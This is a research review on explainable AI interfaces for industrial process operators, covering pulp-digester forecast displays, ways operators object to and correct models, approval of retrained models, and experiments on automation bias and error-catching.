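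In *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI*, a separate team (Zhang, Hall and colleagues, 2022) tested how people use short trees. They asked 57 psychology students to learn how an AI sorted wines into two regions from seven measurements. Some students had a tree of depth 1, 2 or 3 on the screen, and the rest had none. Students with a tree were much more accurate than those without, but accuracy was about the same at every depth. Those with the deepest tree took roughly three times as long to decide as those with the shallowest. They also trusted the AI more, whereas students with trees of depth 1 or 2 seemed to trust it less than those with no tree.

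On an easy task like this one, the extra questions took time and increased trust without improving decisions. The researchers had told the students that the AI was nearly perfect, so the experiment can't show which tree would help someone notice a mistake.

A tree used to explain a more complex model can also match that model's predictions while relying on different variables. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) warn of this problem in *Interpreting Random Forests*, which compares 12 ways of simplifying random forests (models that combine many decision trees) on 67 benchmark data sets and 11 simulated settings. No method was best for every purpose. In a plant, a simplified model that relies on different variables would lead people to check the wrong sensors. AI specialists should therefore compare both the variables and the predictions with the original model's before anyone uses a tree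 as an explanation.

A deeper decision tree doesn't always imitate a neural network more closely. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), ordinary decision trees that imitated a neural network around a single case stopped improving or got worse once the network had more than two or three layers.

Two changes to the display would make the plan safer for operators. First, it could show the three most informative conditions behind a prediction, with a button to open the rest. Each explanation follows one path through the tree, so a tree of depth 8 gives at most eight conditions to read, even if the tree has 256 leaves. Second, the display should show when the tree and the model disagree. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) advises flagging the regions where a surrogate is unreliable. If the model forecasts 34 and the tree gives 31, the tree doesn't explain that forecast, and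 the display should show a message that no reliable explanation is available.

### Past situations that turned out well

The pulp dashboard by Zhang and colleagues builds on what operators already do, which is to search old records for a similar situation. It works in five steps:

1. The user sets a target zone for the kappa number, in this case 27 to 32.
2. The software searches the model's training data for the five past cases closest to the present one that fall inside the zone.
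3. A graph shows the present case as a red line and the five past cases as lines within a green band.
4. When the operator clicks on a past case, bars show how much each sensor counted in that case and in the present one.
5. The operator chooses sensors and plots their readings, then and now, in a single chart.

If the current forecast is 34 and a past case stayed near 30, the operator might see that the two temperature curves match until 3 a.m., when the current one dips. The dip is a possible cause of the higher forecast, and the past curve shows the operator the normal temperatures to return to.

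Zhang and colleagues call the past cases counterfactuals, but acknowledge that the cases don't identify the smallest change that would have led to a different forecast, which counterfactual explanations normally identify. One of the methods they borrowed from has a step that the dashboard leaves out. After finding a past case with a different outcome, as the dashboard does, the method copies that case's sensor histories into the present case one at a time until the model's prediction changes, and the sensors it had to copy are the explanation.

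The difference matters when the operator has to choose a remedy. Suppose the closest past case had a higher temperature, more alkali, a lower production rate and different chips. The operator can't tell from it whether more heat alone would be enough. The copying method might show that raising the temperature alone would bring the forecast down to 31. However, that result describes only the model, and unlike the past case, which really happened, it may rest on a combination of readings that could never occur in the digester.

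Another problem is that the search returns only cases that ended well. If operators added heat in 25 similar situations and 5 ended inside the zone, the dashboard would show only those 5, and adding heat would look dependable even though it failed 20 times. A better design would show the closest cases whatever their outcome and mark the failures.

Zhang and colleagues tested the prototype with five operators at one plant in February 2024. The operators explored it, answered factual questions with some help, investigated a forecast and said what they would do about it. Four said the past cases and the importance scores together best helped them understand the model's predictions. Three chose the past cases alone for deciding what to adjust, and one chose both. Nearly all used the chart comparing past and present readings heavily. The researchers noticed that some operators relied mainly on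 the past cases, so the survey may overstate how much the scores helped.

The prototype also had incorrect sensor names, both in the model and on the screen. The researchers discovered this too late to fix it, so they told the operators and asked them to treat the prototype as a mock-up. All five operators still rated their understanding of the importance scores at six out of seven. They probably understood what the bars were for, but the wrong names can't have helped them find a cause, and on a real shift an operator would have gone to check the wrong sensor.

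Some operators were dissatisfied when the past readings didn't closely match the present ones. They wanted to know the date of each case, whether a value came from a sensor or the laboratory, and what else was happening in the plant at the time. The guidebook from the EXPLAIN project reports that a later dashboard for copper flotation drew old trends on top of current data, which could confuse operators.

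### Which elements suit which group

Most designs rest on less evidence than this. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) reviewed 17 papers on AI interfaces at work, 11 of which proposed frameworks without testing them. This table's entries for the three groups are therefore judgements based on each group's duties, and the last column describes the evidence.

| Design element | Operators | Domain experts | AI specialists | Evidence |
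|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | The usual error for forecasts like this one, in familiar units | Errors for each material and production rate | How often the ranges miss, and when | Operators ask for it; tests in medicine gave mixed results |
| Similar past cases | The closest few, with dates and what operators did | Failures as well as successes | How much similar data the model had in training | Five operators liked them; no test of decisions |
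| What-if controls | Only within limits that engineers have checked | Any input, to test whether the model responds sensibly | Many inputs at once, to find where the model breaks down | Designers' recommendations |
| Contributions of inputs | Two or three, each with a direction and a unit | The full list, to compare with the chemistry | The full list, with checks of its accuracy | Operators often misread raw scores |
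| Warning that conditions are new | The reason, and what to do instead | Which condition is new | How far the inputs are from the training data | Recommendations; no test with plant operators |

Uncertainty is the most researched element. In Ljungberg and Kjellberg (2026), *Designing for Uncertainty in AI*, a master's thesis written at ABB, six operators at a Swedish paper mill, none of whom used a predictive system, described how they handle uncertain situations. The researchers then built a prototype and tried it with people from another shift. They concluded that operators will trust a confidence figure only if it comes with an explanation and a record of past accuracy. They also report that showing uncertainty led to more reflective decisions, although this finding is based on interviews and on operators thinking aloud while using the prototype.

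The thesis also shows how an operator can use an uncertainty range. When the mill switches to brighter pulp, starting the bleaching too late costs much more than starting too early, so operators start early and waste some of the chemical. With only a forecast of two o'clock, they can't tell how early to start. If the display also shows that forecasts are usually accurate to within 20 minutes, they can start at 1:40.

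How a display words uncertainty affects how people use its predictions. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) cites a skin cancer screening experiment in which people adjusted their reliance on the AI more appropriately when it expressed uncertainty as a frequency. For example, a digester display could show that 8 of the last 10 forecasts for this kind of wood were within 3 points. Vague hedges seem to work less well. In earlier research reviewed in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept the AI's answers, but no more accurate.

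Even a precise uncertainty score often isn't enough to check a prediction. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts were shown blood cell images with a model's prediction and an uncertainty score. When the prediction was wrong, they still agreed with it in 12 of 30 responses. Some of the wrong predictions had misleadingly low uncertainty scores. An uncertainty display can do harm if an AI specialist hasn't checked it against real results.

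For conditions that the model hasn't seen, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) recommends training operators to read uncertainty estimates or adding software that flags potentially unreliable predictions. It advises operators to respond to these predictions conservatively by triggering a safety barrier. This is sensible for a hydrogen leak, but a digester operator has no equally obvious safe choice, because too much heat and too little both spoil the pulp.

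Warnings could also make people distrust the model in general. *To Err Is AI! Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance* (2024) describes an experiment in which 234 participants examined an AI system's errors before using it. The exercise was meant to teach them when to rely on the system, but they just relied on it less. This result may not apply to warnings about individual forecasts, because it comes from a training exercise. Still, it is a reason to make warnings specific. A warning such as "no similar chips in the training data" gives the operator something to check, unlike "AI can make mistakes".

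A what-if control shows how the model responds to a change, which may differ from how the plant would respond. This makes it useful to engineers looking for faults in the model, but it could mislead operators. If the model gets the direction of cooking's effect wrong, an engineer will recognise the fault at once, but an operator under pressure might act on the prediction and cook the pulp less. The EXPLAIN guidebook recommends letting operators explore how different actions might affect the process, but they should get the control only after engineers have used it to test the model.

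Satisfaction ratings are a poor guide to which explanations work. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, had 10 novices and 10 machine-learning experts use importance scores and related graphs. The novices rated the explanations more highly than the experts, who were more critical of their detail and completeness. The difference was only marginally significant and the study did not involve industrial plants, but it suggests that people who know little about AI may approve explanations that a specialist would reject. In *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), showing explanations as saliency visualisations instead of bar charts made a system feel more predictable, but participants were no better at predicting what it would do.

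### Readable models or explained ones

Some researchers think plants should use models that people can read directly, such as a small decision tree or a formula with a few terms. The model is then its own explanation, so the explanation can't differ from what the model computes. A process engineer could find a rule in which more cooking raises kappa and reject it before the model makes any forecasts.

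In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained simple models to imitate neural networks. In several cases, the simple model imitated the network closely but predicted real outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. A plant that plans to show people a simple model should at least train one on real outcomes and test how well it predicts.

Mendoza and colleagues reply that readable models often lose accuracy, and that the long branches of a large tree can overwhelm the reader. They argue that a transparent model isn't explainable at all if its design doesn't account for this. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) mentions a method that converts a random forest into a single tree with exactly the same predictions. The explanation then always matches the model, but even the smallest such tree may be far too big for anyone to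 read.

The process engineer at REHAU wanted no more than 15 to 20 if-then rules, which gives a rough limit for the size of a decision tree. Each end point of a tree corresponds to one rule, so a tree of depth 4 would be acceptable, with at most 16 end points, but the 32 end points of a full tree of depth 5 would be too many.

A plant can choose between a readable model and an opaque one by testing both in the same shadow run. If the readable model's average error is 3.2 points and the opaque one's is 3.0, the difference is negligible for a target zone 5 points wide, and the mill should take the model its engineers can check. If the errors are 3.2 and 1.5, the opaque model would prevent a lot of bad pulp, and the extra work of checking it is probably worthwhile.

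### One screen or a separate one for each group

The forging interface is a compromise, with a shared main screen and separate explanations for each group. The argument for tailoring the explanations is that operators have no time for details that AI specialists need, but nobody has shown that it leads to better checking. Mendoza and colleagues proposed an experiment in which half of each group would get tailored explanations and the other half untailored ones. They planned to measure what people remembered, how they rated the explanations, and how much time and effort they needed to understand them. These measures would not show whether tailoring helps anyone spot a wrong prediction.

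The ratings in *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability* don't fill this gap. All 20 participants worked with AI, and each rated the explanations twice, once as a developer and once in the role of a worker, so the "worker" ratings show what AI professionals imagine workers want.

Separate explanations also make it harder for the groups to talk to each other. Suppose an operator phones a process engineer at night about the forecast of 34. The operator's short tree shows temperature as the main reason, but the engineer's screen uses a different tree and shows alkali. They first have to work out why their screens show different reasons, while production continues.

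This is simple to avoid if the explanations come from a decision tree. The standard method of growing a tree picks each question without looking ahead, so the first three questions are the same whether the tree stops there or continues to depth 8. If specialists make the operator's version by cutting off the engineer's tree at depth 3, the engineer sees the operator's three conditions followed by up to five more.

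Every group should see the same facts: the forecast and when the model made it, the target zone, the sensor readings, the recent errors and any warning about new conditions. Only the amount of explanation needs to differ. The plant also has to decide where to show the explanation. The EXPLAIN guidebook notes that putting it in the normal process display helps operators relate it to what the process is doing. A separate display can reduce confusion, but it competes for the operator's attention.

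## How can each group object to a model's output, and what happens to the objection?

An operator who doubts a forecast can ignore it at once, but the model will repeat the mistake on the next shift unless the objection reaches someone who can change it. Correcting the model usually takes days or weeks, because a process engineer has to judge whether the operator is right, an AI specialist has to retrain the model and a manager has to approve the new version. Pulp operators who helped design a way of objecting wanted it to be quick, help them on the same shift and lead to improvements they could see.

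### Four acts behind one button

People can override a single recommendation, flag an output as suspect, correct the model's reasons, or ask the plant to withdraw the model. Interfaces often provide one "thumbs down" button for all of these, so the AI specialist has to guess what the user meant. A thumbs down on a forecast of 34 could mean that the operator expects 31, that a sensor is dirty, that the model shouldn't be using the date, or that nobody on the shift believes the forecasts any more.

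| Act | Who can do it | How fast it takes effect | What it doesn't change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override one recommendation | Operators, or domain experts through standing instructions | At once, though the pulp shows the result hours later | The model, which will recommend the same thing next time |
| Flag an output as suspect | All three groups | Seconds to record, then hours or days until someone investigates | The process and the model |
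| Correct the model's reasons | Domain experts, often at an operator's suggestion, with AI specialists doing the retraining | Days or weeks, including tests and approval | Tonight's forecasts |
| Ask for withdrawal | Anyone can ask, and one named person decides | Minutes, if that person is on call and can hide the output | The fault itself |

The times are estimates for models that forecast or recommend. Stopping closed-loop AI is harder because something else has to take over the valves.

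An operator should be able to override a recommendation on a hunch, since the decision affects only the pulp now in the digester. Retraining the model should require more evidence, because every shift uses it.

### What pulp operators asked for

In *eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators*, Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues (2025) worked with 12 operators to design feedback on a kappa forecast. They began by interviewing five operators in a mill's control room for 30 to 40 minutes each. These operators wanted to address the AI much as they would a colleague, but more bluntly, and they wanted it to respond. One suggested it could ask a question back or propose a different action.

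The operators had already used an AI system with a feedback feature in the bleaching stage, and it had failed. The master's thesis behind the study, *Improving Artificial Intelligence Through User Feedback in eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Systems* (Hashmati and Wärnberg, 2024), gives several reasons. The system wasn't connected to the software that controlled the bleaching, so someone had to update it by hand, and its answers changed so much between updates that one operator compared them to "a roller coaster". Feedback went to the developers, who changed the program later. Many operators saw no improvement and stopped using the system. One said that a small update every three months would keep people motivated, but that after a year without any difference they would wonder why they bothered. Poor recommendations were also part of the problem, so a better feedback form alone probably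 wouldn't have been enough.

The researchers then held a workshop with six operators, in three sessions of two. They brought printed designs, which the operators could change or reject. The operators disliked rating the forecasts because it helped only the AI. An alternative emerged in the first session: an interactive forecast graph. The operator drags an event into the graph, such as a delivery of moist chips or a change in the H-factor, and immediately sees an updated forecast. The AI specialists get a label for something the model didn't account for. The other two pairs also liked the idea.

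In the last phase, three operators who had not taken part in the earlier phases each spent about 45 minutes trying a clickable prototype from their control room. Their tasks included leaving a comment that the forecast relied too much on two sensors and adding an H-factor change to the graph. All three were generally positive about the graph, and one remarked that "today we guess a lot". They wanted statistics on how the models had improved. The prototype's scoreboard offered rewards such as a coffee break for every 50 points the operators earned together, but they were sceptical about collecting points and felt it could make the tool seem less serious.

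Hashmati and colleagues ended with eight recommendations:

- Give operators something useful immediately in return for their feedback.
- Let them choose between several models.
- Offer a quick option, such as tick boxes.
- Let them add detail by dragging in sensors or events, which is faster than typing.
- Keep a text box for anything else.
- Show how feedback has improved the AI.
- Avoid points and rewards, unless they are unobtrusive and optional.
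- Display past feedback together with the model's reasoning at the time.

Nobody used the design for weeks on real shifts, so the study can't show whether operators would keep giving feedback, the point on which the bleaching system failed. Hashmati and colleagues call for longer trials with more operators.

The graph's forecast horizon is also too short to show the effect of an H-factor change. The underlying model forecasts kappa 90 minutes ahead, but the thesis gives a delay of five to six hours between an H-factor change and its effect. If the model represents the process correctly, its forecast should hardly move when an operator adds an H-factor change.

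Dragging events into the graph also mixes experiments with objections. An operator who adds wetter chips may know that they are coming or may only want to see what the forecast would do. If the software stores both as labels, hypothetical events end up in the training data. In the thesis's version, the event later turns green if it made the forecast more accurate and grey if it didn't. This helps, but a tick box for "this is really happening" would be more reliable. The screen should also make clear that dragging an H-factor change into the graph doesn't change the digester, because most operators in Zhang and colleagues' earlier test believed that a forecasting model could adjust the process.

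When operators can choose the model, they may favor the one that agrees with them most often. An operator who expects a value of 31 and has five models to choose from can probably find one that forecasts 31. Hashmati and colleagues expect that operators will use inaccurate models less and less, in "a kind of natural selection", but the most popular model may not be the most accurate. Specialists should therefore retire models on the basis of their measured errors.

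The tick boxes are also ambiguous. They let an operator mark the forecast kappa as higher than expected, lower than expected or as expected. An operator who ticks "higher than expected" may think the forecast is wrong, or may believe it and be surprised by the pulp's behaviour. A separate box for "I think this forecast is wrong" would let the specialist distinguish between the two.

### Objecting before and after a model goes live

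The EXPLAIN Project's guidebook divides user involvement into three stages. In explanatory training, domain experts and AI specialists examine outputs and explanations together while they build the model. In explanation review, domain experts check what the trained model has learned. In the last stage, interactive validation and feedback, users in the plant question outputs and can trigger further training.

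Objections are much easier to act on in the first two stages. If a process engineer notices during the review that the model gets the effect of cooking backwards, the specialists can fix it before any operator sees a forecast. Once the model is running, correcting the same error requires retraining, which the guidebook says can take hours or days for complex models. An operator who objects during a night shift therefore can't expect a better forecast that night.

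ABB, which took part in the project, didn't want operators' feedback to retrain the live model directly. According to Hashmati and Wärnberg, the company required that a data scientist be able to discard unsuitable feedback and test the effect of the rest first. It also wanted simple feedback to take no more than ten seconds, and nothing to pop up during an upset. One bleaching operator, however, thought the old system would have improved faster if it had learned by itself. One possible compromise on ABB's list is to let operators retrain a private copy of the model and see how its forecasts differ from the live model's.

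The EXPLAIN project ended in April 2025 with few of these ideas in daily use in a process plant. The German partners' final report, *Sachbericht zum Verwendungsnachweis*, describes one running system with explanations and feedback, a daily forecast of electricity prices at the power company LEAG. LEAG also tested a dashboard for unusual plant conditions with control-room operators, but only at its training simulator, and still planned to use it in the power station. At the Swedish mining company Boliden, the partners had "prepared and initiated" full integration.

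*EXPLAIN brings explainable, trustworthy and human-centred AI to industry* (2025), a press release from ITEA, the research programme that ran the project, is more positive. It mentions "tangible results for Boliden" without describing them, and reports four prototypes at technology readiness level 6 or above, which roughly means they have worked in a realistic environment. Viking Analytics has launched a product for monitoring machine vibration, and the electronics company Prodrive uses a visual inspection tool internally. Neither document reports that a digester forecast is in use, how many objections users made, or how many of those objections changed a model.

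### Training a model on corrected reasons

Users of LEAG's price forecast can flag a factor they consider irrelevant to the current forecast. The EXPLAIN Project's researchers in Darmstadt developed RioT ("Right on Time"), a method that feeds such corrections back into the model.

Training normally adjusts a model to make its forecast errors as small as possible. To correct its reasons, a specialist can add a penalty for using the flagged input. In a simple version, training minimises

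forecast error + λ × (influence of the flagged input)²

where an explanation method measures the influence and the specialist chooses λ, the strength of the penalty. Suppose the digester model uses the day of the month and a process engineer flags it. With the date, the average squared error is 9.0 and the date's influence is 0.5. Without the date, the error is 9.6. If λ is 4, the total is 9.0 + 4 × 0.25 = 10.0 with the date and 9.6 without it, so training favours the version that ignores the date. If λ is only 1, the totals are 9.25 and 9.6, and the date stays.

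The model is now slightly less accurate on old data. That loss is worth accepting if the date only mattered by coincidence, because the coincidence won't last, but not if the person who flagged the input was mistaken. Some pulp operators in the Swedish tests couldn't see why recent kappa readings mattered for forecasting kappa. If they had flagged those readings and a specialist had applied a strong penalty, the model would have lost one of its best inputs. If the squared error rose from 9 to 25, for example, the typical error would rise from three points to five.

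A domain expert should approve each correction, and the AI specialist should compare the corrected model with the original on data that neither has seen. An input that is irrelevant now, such as the reading from a heater that is switched off, may be important later, so the penalty for using a flagged input should apply only to similar situations. If the explanation method measures influence badly, the model can avoid the penalty and still use the input, or replace it with another that carries the same information.

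Specialists can also teach the model the correction with artificial examples. They copy the case, change the flagged input at random and keep the outcome the same, so that the model learns to ignore that input. According to the final report, these examples must be realistic for the process. If a copy doubled the steam flow but left the temperature unchanged, for example, the model would learn from conditions that can't occur in a real digester.

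### One objection, from the control room and back

The mill has just switched to its new chips, and nobody has noticed that the model's forecasts are two points too high. At 2 a.m., the model forecasts a kappa number of 34 for 6 a.m. Temperature and alkali have been steady all night, so the operator expects about 31.

| Who and when | What they do | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, 2 a.m. | Leaves the temperature alone, flags the forecast and ticks "new chips" | The forecast, model version and screen contents, the operator's estimate of 31, and the fact that nobody changed the cooking |
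| Operator, 6 a.m. | Checks the outlet reading, which is 31.5 | The measured value, linked to the flag |
| Process engineer, that morning | Confirms when the chips arrived, compares the meter with a laboratory test and warns all shifts about the forecasts | The verdict, the evidence and a temporary instruction with an end date |
| AI specialist, that week | Confirms the bias, then trains a version that uses chip type as an input | Errors for each type of chip before and after, the training data and both versions |
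| Production manager, after a shadow run | Approves the new version | The approval, its conditions and how to return to the old version |
| Operator, next shift | Reads the reply under the original flag and can reopen the case | What changed, from which date, and whether the operator is satisfied |

The single miss proves little, but the flag gives the specialist a reason to investigate and a date to start from. Averaging the errors of the first 18 forecasts for the new chips, three days' worth, would be enough to reveal a bias of two points.

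Even if the pulp had come out at 34, the operator would still need a reply. The engineer could explain that the new chips need more cooking than the old ones, and the operator could use that information the next night.

Under ABB's requirements, the system shouldn't store personal information about who gave feedback, but the guidebook recommends giving more weight to experienced people, which is difficult if nobody knows who they are. Storing only the shift would do little to hide a person's identity, because one or two operators sit at each workstation in the control room that ABB studied. It would be more honest to record the name and agree in writing that managers won't use the flags to assess anyone.

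### Approving the retrained model

Process plants already have a procedure for approving modifications, called management of change. Before someone replaces a pump with a different type or raises an operating limit, they describe the change and the reason for it. Engineers from the affected areas look for new hazards, and an authorized manager approves the change. The plant then updates its instructions and trains the operators before using the modified equipment. Temporary changes have an end date. Swapping a part for an identical one normally doesn't need the full procedure.

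A retrained model can look like an identical part, because it has the same name, inputs and screen. But it may respond differently to the same pulp, so the plant should treat it as a change. Full reviews of every update would take so long that people would look for ways around them, and a sensible plant would match the review to the risk:

- For retraining on newer data with the same inputs and the same use, an AI specialist and a process engineer sign a short form after agreed tests.
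- For a new input, a new type of wood or a correction to the model's reasons, the plant adds a shadow run and a manager's approval.
- For a new use, such as connecting a forecast to a controller, the plant carries out the full review, including safety engineers.

Five small updates that each shift the forecast by half a point in the same direction could pass individually, yet together they would move it by 2.5 points, half the width of the digester's target zone. Each new version should therefore be compared with the last fully reviewed version as well as the one just before it.

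Withdrawing the model should be faster than approving it. The named person can hide the forecasts first and fill in the form afterwards, because the mill is only going back to a procedure it has already approved. This works only if operators still practise running the digester without the model.

### How objections go wrong

Counting overrides isn't enough to tell good judgement from habit. Suppose a model makes 200 recommendations and 20 of them are wrong. One operator rejects 16 of the wrong ones and 4 of the good ones. Another rejects one in ten without looking, on average 2 wrong ones and 18 good ones. Both operators have 20 overrides in the log. To tell them apart, the mill needs a short reason for each override and some evidence of what would have happened without it. That evidence is hard to get because nobody carried out the rejected recommendation, but a process engineer can review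 a sample of cases. The sample should include accepted recommendations, because people also accept out of habit.

A model can learn an operator's mistakes from feedback. According to the guidebook, operators may label similar situations differently depending on their experience. They may also have no way of knowing the right answer. One bleaching operator told Hashmati and Wärnberg that metals and impurities affect the result but that neither people nor computers can measure them. A function ABB built for the LEAG dashboard can spread such mistakes, because when an operator marks an alert as false, the software applies that judgement to similar cases and filters out future false alarms. This spares operators many pointless alerts, but if the first one was an early sign of a failing pump, the software may hide the next sign. Filtered alerts should stay on a list that an engineer reviews, and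 each filter should expire unless someone renews it.

Operators' own corrections can distort a model's training in a similar way. If an operator adds heat after a forecast of 34, the pulp may come out at 31. Retraining the model on that result without a record of the added heat would teach it to predict 31 the next time, so the operator would get no warning.

Operators can face subtle pressure not to override a model. If they accept bad advice they can blame the model, but rejecting good advice is visibly their own mistake. If managers then set a target for how many recommendations operators should accept, the log will show more acceptances, which can look like growing trust even if the advice hasn't improved. Plants can reduce the pressure by making it equally easy to accept or reject advice, with the same number of clicks and the same request for a reason. Rewards for feedback, such as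 points toward a coffee break, create the opposite problem because they give teams a reason to object even when they see nothing wrong.

Some objections go unanswered. If a mill gets six forecasts a day and operators flag a third of them, it will collect about 60 flags a month. Answering them at 20 minutes each would take an engineer 20 hours, which few plants will have set aside. The engineer can save time by grouping flags with the same likely cause and answering each group once, within a fixed period such as a week. Rejected flags need an answer too. According to Hashmati and Wärnberg, operators are used to this because the engineers who maintain their control systems explain why they haven't followed a suggestion. If the mill can't find the hours, it should ask for fewer flags, for example by having operators flag a forecast only when it differs from their own estimate by more than three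 points.

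## Do people catch a model's mistakes when tested?

In experiments, people have caught anything from a fifth of an AI's mistakes to nearly all of them. Factory workers inspecting circuit boards did best, probably because they could see each board for themselves. In a simulated control room, 18 of 42 engineering students accepted a wrong diagnosis, although they could have checked the readings that contradicted it with one mouse click. More recent experiments with AI advice in a simulated chemical plant don't show whether people catch mistakes, because the researchers describe no case in which the advice was wrong.

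### Why average accuracy hides the answer

The simplest way to test people who work with a model is to count how many of their final decisions are right. That count mixes two skills, accepting the model's right outputs and correcting its wrong ones:

joint accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

Here p is the model's own accuracy, a is the share of its right outputs that people accept, and r is the share of its wrong outputs that they correct. The formula counts every right output that people reject as a wrong decision, which fits a choice between two answers, such as whether a part is faulty.

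Suppose the digester model's forecasts point to the right decision about the cooking temperature 95% of the time, and operators accept 99% of the right forecasts and correct 30% of the wrong ones. Joint accuracy is then 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.9555, slightly better than the model alone. If operators accept only 97% of the right forecasts, joint accuracy falls to 0.9365, and the mill would make more right decisions by always following the model.

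In 2,000 forecasts, about eleven months' worth, the model gets 100 wrong and the operators correct 30 of them. In the first case they also reject 19 good forecasts, so their intervention helps overall. In the second case they reject 57 good forecasts, so it does more harm than good.

Operators who accept every right forecast and correct only 11 of the 100 wrong ones also reach a joint accuracy of 0.9555. Joint accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether a mill's operators catch 30 mistakes or 11.

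People who review a model's outputs improve on its accuracy only if r is greater than p(1 − a)/(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy, a is the share of its right outputs that they accept, and r is the share of its mistakes that they correct. If the model is 95% accurate, they must correct 19% of its mistakes to break even when they reject 1% of its right outputs, and 57% when they reject 3%. If the model is 99% accurate and they reject 1% of its right outputs, they must correct 99% of its mistakes to break even.

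Checking a good model can still be worthwhile, because the formula gives every error the same weight and some errors may cost more than others. If rejecting a right forecast costs the mill 1 unit and following a wrong one costs 10, the operators who reject 57 good forecasts and miss 70 bad ones cost it 757 units, compared with 1,000 if they accept every forecast. A useful test therefore reports a and r separately so that the plant can apply its own costs.

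### Factory workers who could see the defect

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports an unusually realistic test at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. Forty-eight factory workers had 35 minutes to approve or reject circuit boards in 200 photographs, or about ten seconds per board. An AI model gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100. The workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the model could make mistakes, but not how often it made them. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heat map highlighting where a board looked different from a faultless one.

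| | Score only | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Typical time per board | 5.0 seconds | 4.9 seconds |

The heat maps helped with both skills and did not slow the workers down. Judging by the published accuracy figures, the model misjudged only 5 of the 200 boards, so p is 0.975. The formula then gives a joint accuracy of 98.6% for workers who saw the heat map and 93.3% for those who saw only the score, which is lower than the 97.5% the model would have achieved by itself.

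Most of the gain came from workers rejecting fewer correct outputs. Workers with only a score rejected an average of about 13 of the 195 correct outputs, compared with 3 for workers with a heat map. The average number of mistakes caught rose only from about 4.3 to 4.8 out of five. Every worker saw the same five mistakes, so the 96.9% figure for workers with a heat map could have been different if those mistakes had been easier or harder to spot.

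A worker can check the model's score against the photograph of the circuit board. If the heat map highlights a connector and the connector is fine, the worker can see that the model is wrong. A digester operator can't check a kappa forecast this way, because the pulp won't come out for another four hours. Operators would probably catch far fewer than 97% of wrong kappa forecasts, however good the display.

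Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2024 with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heat maps again improved the average result, by 4.7 percentage points on a measure that gives equal weight to X-rays with and without lesions. But the radiologists corrected fewer of the model's mistakes with a heat map (50.8%) than without one (57.7%). The average rose because they accepted more of the model's correct outputs with a heat map (82.1%) than without one (72.4%). The researchers report no significance test for the drop in corrections, so it may be due to chance.

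The X-rays also show why the consequences of each kind of error matter. The model misjudged 5 of the 50, so it was 90% accurate by itself, while the formula gives only 79% for radiologists with heat maps. Yet the radiologists found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, compared with 71.4% for the model. They raised many false alarms to miss fewer lesions, which is sensible if a false alarm leads to another scan and a miss leaves a cancer untreated.

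In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2024) report two experiments that simulated quality control in a chocolate factory, where participants decided whether moulds contained faulty bars. They conclude that highlighting with heat maps can discourage people from putting effort into their own analysis, although participants differed widely. A worker who looks only at the highlighted areas will miss any defect that the model has missed.

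### Following a wrong diagnosis in a simulated control room

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. The definition in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) includes favouring the system's suggestion even when other information contradicts it. Psychologists were studying this in process control long before today's AI. The automated aids they tested were simple, but the experiments are still useful because they measured what people did when an aid that had always been right was suddenly wrong.

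Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used AutoCAMS, a simulation of a space capsule's life-support system. The system keeps oxygen, pressure and other quantities within limits until a valve or sensor fails. The participant then has to identify the fault, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand during the repair. The participants, 56 engineering students, learned the system in a four-and-a-half-hour training session and had to pass a test on it.

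On the second day, the students worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults each. Fourteen of them diagnosed every fault themselves. The other 42 had an automated aid in the second, third and fourth blocks. For a third of these students, the aid only diagnosed the fault. For another third, it also listed what to do, and for the rest, it carried out the steps once they had confirmed the diagnosis. The researchers warned all 42 that the aid wasn't perfect and told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

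The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly in a row, then got an extra one wrong. Of the 42 students using the aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. The aid did more for some students than for others, but this made no clear difference, as 6, 7 and 5 students accepted the wrong diagnosis in the three groups of 14. Each student faced only one wrong diagnosis, so the share who would accept one is uncertain, and the result is consistent with anything from about 30% to 60%.

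Nearly half of the students with an aid ordered the wrong repair the first time it failed. Average accuracy alone would have hidden this problem, because over all 19 faults they were right about 98% of the time, compared with about 91% for students without an aid. They were also faster and reported less workload.

Of the 18 students who missed the mistake, only 7 had stopped checking. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. Students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had before, presumably because the readings didn't fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it moved on at their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suspect that many of them looked at the numbers without taking them in. In the last block, without the aid, the students who had used it diagnosed faults at least as well as in the first, so they hadn't lost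 the skill.

In a second experiment, researchers stopped the simulation right after each of 88 students made a decision and asked what the student had looked at and what it showed. The researchers concluded that people follow a wrong diagnosis for three reasons: they check too little, they check without paying attention, or they notice the contradiction and trust the aid anyway. Only the first would show up in a record of which screens an operator opened. If a mill made operators tick a box for each sensor they had checked, they could tick every box and still miss as many mistakes. Asking operators for their own estimate before they see the forecast might work better, since it is hard to estimate a kappa number without reading the trends, but these experiments didn't test that.

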